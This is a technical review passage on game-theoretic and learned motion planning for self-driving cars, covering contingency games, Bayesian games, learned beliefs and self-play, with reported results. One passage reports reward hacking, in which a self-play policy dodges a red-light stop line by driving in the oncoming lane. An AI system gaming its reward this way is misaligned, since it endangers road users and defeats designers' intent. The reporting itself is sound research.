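When two objectives explain a driver's motion equally well, a planner can keep both and look for a plan that works for either. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction. The driver of an oncoming car may also go straight, or turn left across the ego vehicle's path. Until the oncoming car begins to turn, its motion fits both objectives equally well.

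Because both explanations fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the belief where it started, say at 50% for each. A maximum-likelihood method ignores the starting probabilities and returns whichever goal its search happens to reach. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, simulated this junction and found that a wide range of goals fitted the early motion almost equally well. The maximum-likelihood planner settled on "straight", and the ego vehicle drove on aggressively. When the other car turned, the estimate changed to "left", but it was too late for the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. In the merge example, M should wait once the probability reaches one-third. A 50% chance of a left turn is well above that threshold, but a planner that treats the chance as zero does not wait.

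### A copy of the car for each guess

The planner in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* adds one copy of the other car to the game for each hypothesis about it. If a slow car in the next lane might pull out, one copy pulls out and another stays in its lane. Each copy has its own cost function, and the solver finds a single equilibrium for the ego vehicle and all the copies.

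The probabilities determine who has to avoid a collision. Formally, only the copies have a collision constraint. But the ego vehicle's cost includes each copy's cost, multiplied by the odds of that hypothesis:

L_ego + [p/(1 − p)] · L_copy, with one such term for each copy.

The ego vehicle weights the copy's cost nine times as heavily as its own at p = 0.9, so it keeps out of the way. At p = 0.1, that ratio is one-ninth, and the ego vehicle mostly leaves the copy to avoid the collision.

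The crossing game gives a neat version of this. Suppose the ego vehicle is car 1, both cars weight delay equally, and car 2 will cross its path with probability p. The method uses feedback strategies, so the ego vehicle expects car 2 to stay 2 seconds behind it whenever it arrives. It therefore minimises

(t₁ − 5)² + [p/(1 − p)] · (t₁ + 2 − 5)²,

and the solution is t₁ = 5 − 2p. The ego vehicle makes a share p of the 2-second adjustment and leaves the rest to car 2. With p close to 1 it hurries through at 3 seconds, and with p close to 0 it arrives at 5 and expects car 2 to wait until 7.

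This arrangement is risky when an unlikely hypothesis turns out to be true, because the ego vehicle has made almost no allowance for a car that may not wait. The game also assumes that the copy will prevent a crash, so the ego vehicle's cost function does not penalize one.

The researchers computed equilibria for three highway scenes with different probabilities, but did not simulate other drivers responding to the plans. In one scene, the ego vehicle was changing lanes ahead of a car that was probably approaching fast, while another car was probably about to enter the same lane. The ego vehicle had reason to go faster because of the first car and slower because of the second, so it compromised on a moderate speed. The researchers call this compromise problematic in practice and suggest setting one probability well below the other, although the numbers would then measure politeness instead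 of probability. Most of the games took 2 to 3 seconds to solve, but two took 19 and 31 seconds.

### A plan that forks

A driver who is unsure what someone will do often expects to find out soon. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from a pedestrian who is crossing but may turn back. If the car expects no new information, a plan that is safe in both cases has to stop it, which takes steady braking at 1.7 m/s². If the pedestrian's direction will be clear in one second, the car can hold its speed until then and still stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². If the car has to wait two seconds, stopping requires harsh braking at 5 m/s².

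Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, built this reasoning into a trajectory game. The ego vehicle makes a separate plan for each hypothesis θ, and these plans must be identical until a branching time t_b. It chooses them together to

minimise the sum over θ of b(θ) · J(ego plan for θ, other's plan for θ),

where b(θ) is the current probability of θ and J is the ego vehicle's own cost. Every plan must also satisfy the safety constraints for its hypothesis. On each branch, the other person or car plays a best response with the objective that belongs to that branch. The result is a contingency plan, with a shared first part that has to be a good start for every branch.

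This weighting is an ordinary average, so an outcome with a probability of 10% gets 10% of the weight in the cost. But its collision constraint applies in full, however small the probability, as long as the planner includes that hypothesis in the game.

Two older kinds of planner are extreme cases of the branching time t_b. If t_b is the first time step, the plans share nothing, and the ego vehicle has to choose one immediately, usually the plan for the most probable hypothesis. A single plan has to suit every hypothesis if t_b is the last step, which tends to make the ego vehicle brake hard.

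To estimate t_b, the planner treats its previous prediction for each hypothesis as a series of simulated observations. It updates the belief after each observation and records when the entropy falls below a threshold. The estimate is the latest of these times over all the hypotheses. With two hypotheses, the threshold that Peters and colleagues chose corresponds to assigning one of them a probability of about 96%. If the predicted paths separate quickly, the plan can branch early.

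If the planner underestimates how long it will take to learn the other agent's objective, the ego vehicle delays braking. In the pedestrian example, a planner that always assumes the pedestrian's intention will be clear in one more second will hold the vehicle's speed for the first second, and then for another. Replanning doesn't correct this, because each new plan uses the same optimistic estimate.

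Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian and with a car that might change lanes while the ego vehicle overtook it. They used 70 starting positions and five levels of motion noise. Planners that relied on one prediction, either the most probable hypothesis or constant speed, failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in under 1% of runs. Contingency games also had lower costs than a game with a single plan for all hypotheses. Always assuming that the uncertainty would resolve at the next step was less efficient than estimating the branching time t_b, and an "oracle" given the true branching time did best.

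The simulated people knew the true game and played its equilibrium, and the planner's hypotheses always included the true one. The method also treats t_b as fixed while it optimises the plan, so the ego vehicle prepares for information it expects to receive but has no incentive to probe for it. Peters and colleagues keep t_b fixed because games that model learning exactly are generally intractable. Zhu and colleagues' controller, by contrast, uses a tree that includes the effect of its own actions on what it learns.

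### Several forks and longer journeys

A single branching time works poorly when two people reveal their intentions at different moments. If the plan branches when the first person's intention becomes clear, the ego vehicle commits before it knows what the second person intends. If the plan branches only when both intentions are clear, the vehicle cannot use what it learned earlier about the first person. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch more than once. With two people who each have two possible intentions, all four plans begin the same way, then split into two pairs, and each pair splits later.

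In 100 simulated road crossings, two people stood one behind the other, and the one behind started moving later. The multi-branch planner got past both safely within the time limit in 94 runs, and the single-branch planner did so in 66. Only the single-branch planner succeeded in four runs. In the 62 runs where both succeeded, the multi-branch planner had 15% lower cost-function values and changed its controls less abruptly.

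The solver works on the combinations of intentions in parallel and requires them to match only in the parts they share. With the same number of solver iterations, the multi-branch planner took an average of 0.46 seconds per step and the single-branch planner 1.72 seconds. Both times exceed the 0.2-second time step. In some multi-branch failures the ego vehicle slowed too much and found no way through, and in others the solver had not converged and the plan was unsafe. Lechardoy and colleagues also simulated overtaking among four uncertain vehicles, with 16 combinations of intentions. The multi-branch planner finished the manoeuvre safely, with a median of 2.14 seconds per plan, while the single-branch planner did not finish in the simulated time.

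Since these plans cover only a few seconds, a car that handles every encounter well can still miss its motorway exit. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, therefore put a longer-term layer above the contingency games. The designer needs to specify only the ego vehicle's goals, such as returning to the right-hand lane, and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or eventually happen. A program turns these goals into rules about which actions the car must never take, which it may take only a limited number of times, and which it must keep taking when the chance recurs. In each situation, the car solves a contingency game over the moves these rules allow. Schweppe and Schmuck tested the controller in simulated driving and on mobile robots.

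### Every type as a player

In contingency games, only the ego vehicle is uncertain about the others' objectives. In a Bayesian game, every vehicle can have several types, and each type needs its own plan. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats each type as a separate player. For example, an aggressive T and an ordinary T become two players, and M weights both by their probabilities when it plans.

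Their method is fast because this game can be a potential game, whose equilibrium a planner can find by minimising one function. A type's expected cost contains its own driving cost and its collision penalties with every type of every other vehicle, weighted by how likely it is to meet them. Multiplying the whole expected cost by the type's own probability does not change its best response. After this step, the penalty between type tᵢ of one car and type tⱼ of another has the weight p(tᵢ, tⱼ), the probability that both types occur together, in both players' costs. If the penalty itself is the same for both, all the costs fit into a single function:

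P = sum of p(tᵢ) · (own cost of tᵢ) + sum of p(tᵢ, tⱼ) · (penalty between tᵢ and tⱼ).

The requirement of equal penalties also limits other potential games. Huang and colleagues also assume that all the cars share one set of probabilities, Harsanyi's common distribution, because the cars have all seen the same past motion. But two drivers may interpret the same motion differently.

Each penalty involves only two players, so the solver can divide the work among parallel processes. At a three-car crossing with 25 types in total, it took 0.18 seconds, while a standard optimisation program minimising the same function took 62 seconds. iLQGames, which does not use that function, took 254 seconds with only five types and found a poor solution.

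A contingency game is also a potential game under these conditions, so Huang and colleagues could apply their solver to it and compare it with the original method:

| Hypotheses | Original contingency game | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 s | 0.006 s |
| 6 | 0.491 s | 0.014 s |
| 8 | 1.199 s | 0.042 s |
| 10 | 22.771 s | 0.059 s |

Some of this saving may come from solving an easier problem. The faster version penalizes differences between plans before t_b instead of requiring the plans to be identical, and it also uses penalties to prevent collisions.

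Huang and colleagues then ran 500 simulations of a crossing and 500 of a merge. In both, the ego vehicle knew only the probabilities of the other cars' types, while the other cars knew everyone's true intentions. The table shows the closest distance between the ego vehicle and another car in each run, averaged across runs.

| Planner | Crossing | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable types, never updated | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
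| Bayesian game, never updated | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Most probable types, updated | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| Bayesian game, updated | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

At the crossing, the single-guess planner gained most of the Bayesian game's extra distance by updating the probabilities. In the merge, considering all the types mattered more than updating. These figures are weaker evidence about safety than collision counts would be, because an average distance can hide a few dangerous encounters.

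The planner also ran on small robots, computing each plan in about 0.05 seconds. The other vehicles followed paths computed from the same kind of game, and the ego vehicle's target speed was 0.15 metres per second. These runs are good evidence that the computation is practical, but they did not test the planner with human drivers.

### Broadcasting an objective

A planner would have less to guess if cars could send each other their cost functions by radio, but a fault or an attack may make a message wrong. In *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) treat the broadcast cost function as one hypothesis among several.

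Every few time steps, their planner solves the game under each hypothesis and measures how far the predicted motion is from what the cars really did. It gives each hypothesis a likelihood inversely proportional to this difference, then blends the result with the previous belief:

new belief = (1 − γ) · old belief + γ · latest likelihood.

Suppose the planner fully trusts a message at first, but the message's predictions are three times as far from the observed motion as the alternative's. The latest likelihoods are 0.25 for the message and 0.75 for the alternative. If γ = 0.6, the belief in the message falls to 0.55 after one update and 0.37 after two, and the planner switches to the alternative. If γ = 0.2, it switches after five updates.

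The planner acts only on the most probable hypothesis, so it can still commit too early, like any planner with a single guess. Chahine and colleagues suggest using a weighted sum of the cost functions when the unknown is continuous, such as a desired speed. A weighted sum makes less sense for a choice between turning and going straight, since the average of the two goals may be a place no driver wants to go.

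The evaluation covered 200 simulated three-car merges. In half of them, the car that the merging car had to deal with sent a false message. A run counted as "risky" if two cars came within 30% of the collision distance.

| Hypotheses available | False message: risky, crashes | True message: risky, crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 16%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Two alternatives, no message | 2%, 0% | 4%, 2% |
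| Message and both alternatives | 1%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The only crashes happened when the true cost function was missing from the planner's list. In the false-message runs, one of the alternatives matched the true cost function exactly, which made the fault easy to recover from. Chahine and colleagues also tested an overtaking manoeuvre in which none of the alternatives was an exact match, and the cars avoided a collision only when γ was at least 0.8.

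### A belief learned without labels

All of these planners need a list of hypotheses and starting probabilities. Jain and colleagues learn both from recorded encounters, using a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses data into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the data from the code. In their version, the reconstruction passes through a game solver. Training on an encounter works as follows:

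1. The encoder reads the cars' positions and headings over 15 time steps and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a code z, which consists of 16 numbers.
2. The program draws a code from this distribution, and the decoder turns it into a goal position for the other car.
3. The game solver computes how both cars would drive if that were the goal.
4. The program compares this equilibrium with the recorded motion y and adjusts both networks.

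Step 4 uses implicit differentiation to find how a small change in the goal would shift the equilibrium. The networks are trained to maximise

average of log p(y | z) − KL(q(z | y), p(z)).

The first term rewards codes that reproduce the recorded motion. The second term keeps the codes near a standard Gaussian. In it, q is the encoder's distribution, p(z) is the standard Gaussian, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. After training, decoding random codes drawn from that Gaussian gives the prior, meaning the goals to expect before seeing any motion.

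The recordings do not have to include the drivers' goals. The game uses the decoder's output as a goal, so the reconstruction matches the recording only if that output works as a goal. Training the networks on 560 simulated encounters took Jain and colleagues about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer.

On the road, the planner forms its belief about the other car's goal without solving any games. It uses only the encoder and the decoder's goal output, and draws 1,000 samples of the goal in about 7 milliseconds. LUCIDGames has to solve a game for every sample. Its Gaussian belief also has only one peak, so if the other car will go either straight or left, the most probable goal may fall somewhere in between. The decoder can avoid this by mapping a single Gaussian over codes to two separate clusters of goals. The planner then sorts the samples into two groups and solves a contingency game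 that minimises the average cost over the belief.

A 2024 conference paper, *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, introduced the method for motion data alone. The 2026 article reproduces its results and adds camera images.

### 1,500 simulated junctions

The main test used 1,500 trials at the junction with the oncoming car, which was equally likely to turn left or go straight. Varying the ego vehicle's starting position changed which car reached the junction first. Jain and colleagues compared planning over the whole belief with planning for its most probable value. They also tested two maximum-likelihood planners, one starting its search from a random goal and the other from a goal drawn from the learned prior. A fifth planner drew a goal from the prior and ignored the oncoming car's motion.

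The collision rates when the other car turned left were:

| Planner | Left-turning car arrives first | Ego vehicle arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable value of the belief | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Goal drawn from prior, motion ignored | 17.83% | 7.59% |

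Jain and colleagues counted a collision whenever a planner let the cars get closer than a threshold distance, so some of the collisions may have been near misses. They set the threshold by running a planner that knew the other car's true goal and taking the smallest distance between the cars in any of its runs. That planner therefore has a collision rate of zero by definition. The comparison between the planners is still useful because the same threshold applied to all of them.

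When the left-turning car arrived first, maximum-likelihood estimation did hardly better than ignoring the car's motion. Starting the search from the learned prior barely helped, because the search still scored goals only by how well they fit the motion.

Most of the improvement came from the learned belief, and much less came from planning for the whole belief instead of only its most probable value. A planner that used only the most probable value still collided in under 1% of these trials. The percentages are consistent with 129 trials, which would mean one collision for that planner (0.78%), none for the planner that used the whole belief, and 22 for the maximum-likelihood planner with a random start. A planner with a true collision rate of about 2% could also have no collisions in 129 trials, so the difference between 0.0% and 0.78% is only weak evidence that using the whole belief helps.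 The evidence is stronger for trials in which the ego vehicle arrived first, where the percentages fit 580 trials, with 5 collisions for the whole belief and 13 for its most probable value.

Planning for the whole belief made the ego vehicle more cautious. When the left-turning car arrived first, the whole-belief planner performed slightly worse than the planner that used only the most probable value. When the other car went straight, it was also a little too cautious in a few trials. But when the ego vehicle arrived first, the whole-belief planner was safer and more efficient, because the other planner sometimes entered the junction at the same time as the other car and both had to brake.

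### Adding a camera

When a car has just come into view, other vehicles can learn almost nothing about its goal from its motion, but they might learn something from its appearance. Jain and colleagues trained a second version of the networks on images as well as motion and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. An existing vision network reduced each image to 768 numbers, which went into the encoder alongside the car's positions and headings.

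In one experiment, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour acted much like a turn signal. When the left-turning car arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without. When the other car went straight, the ego vehicle also made far fewer unnecessary steering movements with images, because it no longer had to prepare for a turn.

In a second experiment, the images carried less information about whether the other vehicle would turn left. One vehicle in five was a truck, which could not turn left because of a height limit. The rest were cars, which turned left half the time. Before any motion, the chance of a left turn was therefore 40% if the vehicle's type was unknown, 50% if it was a car and zero if it was a truck. When the other vehicle was a truck, the ego vehicle drove on with less steering. When it was a car turning left, the collision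 rate was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without.

Each of these differences in collision rate probably amounts to only two collisions, so the reduction in steering is better supported. The colour experiment also made the cue perfectly reliable, unlike real turn signals, which drivers forget to use or leave on. A network trained on such data would not learn to discount the colour when it is misleading, whereas Chahine and colleagues' planner can stop relying on a message when the car's motion contradicts it.

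### Stuck behind a slower car

A planner cannot identify some objectives, no matter how long it observes the other vehicle. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road, where the rear car had to avoid hitting the front one. The rear driver's desired speed came from one of two groups, centred on about 6 and 14 metres per second. Their networks received 15 time steps of both cars' speeds and had to infer the rear driver's desired speed.

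If the front car does 12 metres per second and the rear car settles at 6, the rear driver evidently wants to do about 6. If the front car does 4 and the rear car follows at 4, the rear driver may want to do 6 or 14. A driver with either preference would be held to 4, so maximum likelihood gives no basis for choosing between them. In the simulations, the learned belief was narrow and correct when the rear car could choose its speed, but stayed broad, with two peaks, and close to the prior when the front car held it up.

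Once the front car turns off, one driver will speed up by 2 metres per second and the other by 10, so a car planning to merge into the gap ahead has to be ready for both.

### Drivers outside the training data

The goals in the junction trials came from the same two clusters as those in the training data. A driver who wanted to make a U-turn there would fit neither. The planner would still divide its belief between the goals it had learned, and could assign a high probability to whichever fitted the motion better, even if neither fitted well. The simulated drivers also chose their actions by solving the game with both cars' true goals, so they had more information than drivers usually have. A human driver may misjudge what the ego vehicle is about to do and respond in a way that none of the branches predicts.

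Adding hypotheses to a contingency game multiplies the combinations of objectives it has to cover. Four other cars with two possible objectives each give 16 combinations, and a third objective for each car raises this to 81. Peters and colleagues report that solution time generally grows with the cube of the problem's size, which would make the larger game about 130 times slower. Huang and colleagues' Bayesian game grows more slowly because it has one plan for each type instead of one for each combination. The third objective would increase the number of plans for the other cars from 8 to 12. But an ego vehicle with only one type has only one plan, which cannot branch when the other cars' objectives become clear, so the vehicle cannot use that information until it next replans.

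## Learning the game, or the driving policy, from data

Jain and colleagues' autoencoder learns other drivers' goals from recorded motion, but the rest of each cost function is still hand-written. Other methods learn more of the cost function, or train a driving policy that needs no explicit cost function for any vehicle when deployed.

Researchers test these methods in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare a method's output with a recording, so nothing the method does can affect the other cars. In a closed-loop test, the method drives a simulated car and the others may react. (This use of "open-loop" has nothing to do with open-loop strategies, the fixed timetables of earlier sections.)

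### A game solver as a network layer

Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, put a potential game inside a neural network that predicts how two cars will merge. A prediction takes four steps:

1. One network reads both cars' recent motion and outputs their preferences, such as their desired speeds.
2. Another network picks the likeliest outcomes and gives each a probability. An outcome specifies which car goes first and roughly when the merge happens.
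3. For each outcome, a game solver finds the equilibrium that fits those preferences.
4. The program converts each equilibrium into a path for both cars.

The solver in step 3 is an implicit layer, meaning that its output is defined by an equation it must satisfy. Here, the slope of the potential function must be zero. Implicit differentiation then shows how a small change in the preferences changes the predicted paths, so the first network can be trained on the recordings through the solver.

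Step 2 is necessary because a potential function may have several optima. Suppose the two cars at the crossing weight delay equally and may go in either order, still 2 seconds apart. The equilibrium with equal multipliers is then (4, 6) if car 1 goes first and (6, 4) if car 2 does. A network trained to output the average of the two would predict (5, 5), a collision. Once the order is fixed, the potential has only one optimum and the solver can find it reliably. Geiger and Straehle prove the same for their merging game once the order and time of the merge are fixed.

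The designers still choose the terms in each driver's objective, which are the gaps between cars, keeping to the centre of the lane, desired speed, gentle acceleration, and not overrunning the end of the ramp. The weight on gaps is the same for both drivers and for every merge, and the first network estimates the other weights. The model therefore represents a driver who minds small gaps less than others do as one who cares more about everything else.

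Geiger and Straehle ran an open-loop test on highD and HEE, a new set of drone recordings that covers about four hours on a 600-metre stretch of motorway. They kept only merges in which two cars interacted and all others were far away, which left 25 from highD and 23 from HEE. The baselines, CS-LSTM and MFP, are neural networks that predict motion without a game-theoretic model. The table gives the average error in metres over 7 seconds.

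| Predictor | highD | HEE |
|---|---|---|
| Game layer | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Game layer with limits on desired speed | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| CS-LSTM | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| MFP | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The basic version of Geiger and Straehle's method beat both baselines on highD but not on HEE. The better version keeps each driver's desired speed within a sensible range of their recent speed, which adds more hand-supplied knowledge. Each training run used fewer than 20 merges, and ordinary neural networks usually need far more, so the comparison favours the method with the most built-in knowledge. Geiger and Straehle caution that the data sets are small.

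They also used the game for a decision that was not in the recordings. A self-driving car on the motorway has a fault and must stop near the end of a ramp, just as another car is joining. They set the faulty car's desired speed to zero and solved the game, which gave two plans: the faulty car stops and the other merges ahead of it, or it creeps forward and the other merges behind. A predictor without explicit preferences could not be adjusted this way, because it has no desired speed to change. But the solver computed both cars' movements, so the example did not test how a real driver would respond.

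### Cost weights that change with the scene

In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train a network to infer each vehicle's cost weights from its surroundings. The network takes in one second of all the vehicles' motion and, if available, a map. An attention mechanism combines these inputs, and the network outputs positive weights on distance from the goal, closeness to others, leaving the lane, and control effort.

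Training uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For each of 500 "expert" trajectories, the program generates 30 alternatives from the same starting point. It then adjusts the network to raise

e^(−cost of the expert trajectory) / sum of e^(−cost of each alternative).

The network learns weights that rate the expert's choice favorably. Liu and colleagues add a penalty for breaking rules such as staying in lane. Their formula evaluates this penalty on the expert trajectories, which do not change as the network learns, so the program presumably applies it to something else.

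Given the weights, a second program solves the forward game for feedback strategies. It adds a term to each vehicle's cost:

λ · KL(vehicle's policy, reference policy).

This Kullback–Leibler (KL) term grows as the vehicle's policy strays from a reference policy built around expert-like behaviour. The coefficient λ depends on the distance d, in metres, to the nearest vehicle or obstacle:

λ = 0.5 + 4.5 · e^(−d²/2).

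λ is about 4.8 at a distance of 0.3 metres and about 0.7 at 2.5 metres. A vehicle therefore stays closest to the reference behaviour when something is near. λ hardly changes beyond 3 metres, so full-size cars on a motorway would need a different setting.

Liu and colleagues ran 50 simulated ramp merges with five cars. They compared their method with KLGame (an earlier planner with a simpler network and a fixed λ), an open-loop game planner by Peters and colleagues, and a planner that forecasts constant speeds. They also tested versions of their method with parts removed.

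| Method | Collisions | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 11.03 |
| Fixed λ | 1 | 12.31 |
| Weights estimated without the network | 2 | 13.37 |
| KLGame | 2 | 13.20 |
| Open-loop game | 3 | 16.09 |
| Constant-speed forecast | 6 | 15.26 |

The collision counts are too close to separate the top four methods. If the position errors are in metres, even the smallest is more than two car lengths, so the learned weights reproduced the merges only roughly. The solver as listed also starts from the expert trajectory, which would make the errors look smaller if the tests did the same. Liu and colleagues also report errors in the inferred weights, but several exceed 2, the largest value their formula can produce.

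The expert trajectories came from running the forward game, not from recorded driving, so the network learned to recover weights from vehicles that behaved as the game assumes. The merges were closed-loop, but all five cars planned with the game. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For a hardware test with two small robots and a person, they trained the strategies on demonstrations people gave with a joystick. The robots swapped places and crossed paths without being told the others' goals, and planned each step in 0.035 seconds.

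### A learned forecast adjusted by a game

*Bayesian Iterative Best Response*, or BIBeR, does without learned cost weights for other drivers. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start from a neural network called LAformer, which predicts five possible paths for each surrounding car and their probabilities. They trained it on 150,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving that comes with a simulator. A rule-based program, SPDM, proposes 128 paths for the ego vehicle. BIBeR does not create any new paths. It repeatedly adjusts how much weight each one gets:

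new weight = old weight · e^(c · R).

R is the path's reward, given the current weights of everyone else's paths, and c is the planner's confidence that the other driver responds as the game predicts.

Suppose LAformer gives T a 70% chance of holding and a 30% chance of yielding, and M has settled on going. Distelzweig and colleagues set the reward for a predicted collision at −1.5. If c is 1, two rounds of updates raise the probability of yielding to 90%. If c is 0.2, they raise it only to 44%. (The real planner averages the penalty over all the ego vehicle's candidate paths, so its updates are gentler.)

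The planner sets c using Bayes' rule, comparing what the driver did with two forecasts, one from the game and one from LAformer alone. If T keeps holding when the game predicted it would yield, c falls and the planner relies more on LAformer's forecast.

Only the ego vehicle is rewarded for progress and comfort. Another driver's reward covers only collisions and near misses, so any reluctance to give way can come only from LAformer's probabilities. With c at 1, enough rounds would make yielding almost certain in the example, even if LAformer's probability for it were 5%. The confidence estimate is then the main protection against an aggressive T, but it can respond only after T has passed up a chance to yield.

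The closed-loop tests scored planners from 0 to 100 on a combination of safety, progress and comfort. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in some tests, and in others a neural network called SMART drove them in a more human-like way. Neither solves a game, so the other cars do not share the planner's model, unlike in most of the simulations in earlier sections. The table covers 30 difficult lane changes and Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly routine scenes. One version of BIBeR first discards proposals that would be unsafe if the other cars kept a constant speed. PDM-Hybrid forecasts before it plans, while DTPP lets its forecasts depend on the ego vehicle's plan.

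| Planner | Lane changes, IDM traffic | Lane changes, SMART traffic | Val14, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIBeR | 81.2 | 70.0 | 87.4 |
| BIBeR with constant-speed filter | 84.5 | 66.0 | 89.6 |
| SPDM alone | 84.1 | 63.4 | 88.5 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 61.7 | 54.3 | 89.4 |
| DTPP | 67.9 | 45.9 | 62.4 |

SPDM alone is the most informative baseline, because it chooses from the same kind of proposals without a game. BIBeR beat it by about 10% in lane changes among SMART drivers, but lost to it among IDM drivers and in routine scenes. The gain came mainly from keeping a safe time to collision, which BIBeR did in 26 of the 30 lane changes and SPDM in 20. BIBeR made slightly less progress than SPDM, and its driving was comfortable in 22 runs, compared with 28 for SPDM.

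Distelzweig and colleagues always update the ego vehicle first, which tends to make the other cars adapt to it. Updating it last made performance much worse. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round of updates. Ten rounds took the planner 0.26 seconds in total, which is too slow for replanning every 0.1 seconds.

### Self-play with varied rewards

In self-play, a policy learns by trial and error among copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way, without any human driving data. They used a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 worlds. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

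A single network controls every road user, but the reward weights are drawn afresh for each one. Reaching a waypoint earns 1. A collision at speed v costs

α + 0.1v,

with α drawn evenly between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the least careful driver therefore loses 1 in a collision and the most careful loses 4. The penalty for leaving the road also varies from 0 to 3, and the penalty for running a red light from 0 to 1. The weight on keeping to the lane direction varies a hundredfold, so a few drivers will go against the traffic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

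Each driver knows its own weights and destination. It can observe the position, direction, speed and size of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their weights, destinations or accelerations. This is close to Harsanyi's construction, except that no one computes an equilibrium. The network learns actions that do well on average against this varied population, and the result may not be a Bayesian equilibrium.

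The network also chooses each action from the current scene alone. Unlike the planners that estimate aggressiveness, it cannot build up a belief about a driver over several seconds. If T refused to yield a moment ago, the policy can take this into account only if T's present position and speed reflect it. So the policy has to drive in a way that is acceptable for all the types T might be.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained policy on three outside benchmarks without any further training. All were closed-loop:

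| Benchmark | Other cars | Self-play policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | Rule-based | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan Val14 | IDM, in lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, on recorded paths | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

The Waymax score is their own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, of which they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest began with vehicles already overlapping or involved an IDM car driving into the ego vehicle.

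BIBeR with its filter scored 92.8 on the same nuPlan scenes with IDM traffic, about one point below the self-play policy. Those scenes are mostly routine, and IDM cars respond to the car in front by a fixed rule. The result is good evidence that the self-play policy works among drivers unlike itself, but weaker evidence about how well it would negotiate with people.

The work's best-known figure, 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a gentler setting, in which the same policy drove all 50 cars, with weights that made every driver put safety first.

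### When the other drivers are not copies

Varying the rewards prepares a policy for unknown costs, but not necessarily for unknown conventions. In the merge example, go/yield and wait/hold are both equilibria with ordinary drivers. If the copies of the policy settle on go/yield, M's cost is 1 and neither car can lower its cost by changing its action alone, so training can leave the convention in place. On a road where ordinary drivers hold their speed, the same M would go and incur a cost of 10. Drawing new reward weights for each car leaves this risk, because every car still runs the same network.

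*SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and rewards the policy for staying close to a model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with a small amount of human data. There is some evidence that Gigaflow's policy needs such data. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated drivers match real ones, it scored 0.62, against 0.66 for the best model trained on recordings and 0.72 for the recorded drivers. The gap was wider on speed, where it scored 0.26 against that model's 0.43.

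An attempt to build a similar system shows how much depends on the details of the rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and far less driving. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 on CARLA's leaderboard routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The gap came largely from red lights, stop signs and unfinished routes. The better policy did about as well as Gigaflow at avoiding collisions with other cars.

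Some of the red-light violations were reward hacking, in which a policy earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy drove around it in the oncoming lane. In another failure, the ego vehicle pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one. Both braked, and then neither tried to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues had also trained the policy with randomly drawn reward weights, but it still did not learn how to end a standoff with a rule-based driver.

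The choice of road users also matters. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians share one model of movement and one way of choosing destinations, and differ mainly in the numbers given to the network. *SHRED* trains each with its own movement model, rewards and goals. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by running self-play on that city's maps.

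### Inspecting and changing the assumptions

With an explicit game, an engineer can inspect the reasons for a prediction. If Geiger and Straehle's model predicts that T will yield, it also outputs the desired speeds and merging order behind that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the engineer can check whether the preferences, the choice of equilibrium or the solver caused the error. The plan also specifies how T should react if M acts differently.

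That account is accurate only if its terms are well chosen. Siebinga and colleagues fitted reward weights to individual human lane changes, and more than a quarter of the fitted models then produced collisions. A self-play policy does not need a cost function fitted to each driver it meets. Its designers still write a reward function, but they use it to create a varied population, and it does not have to describe any particular person correctly.

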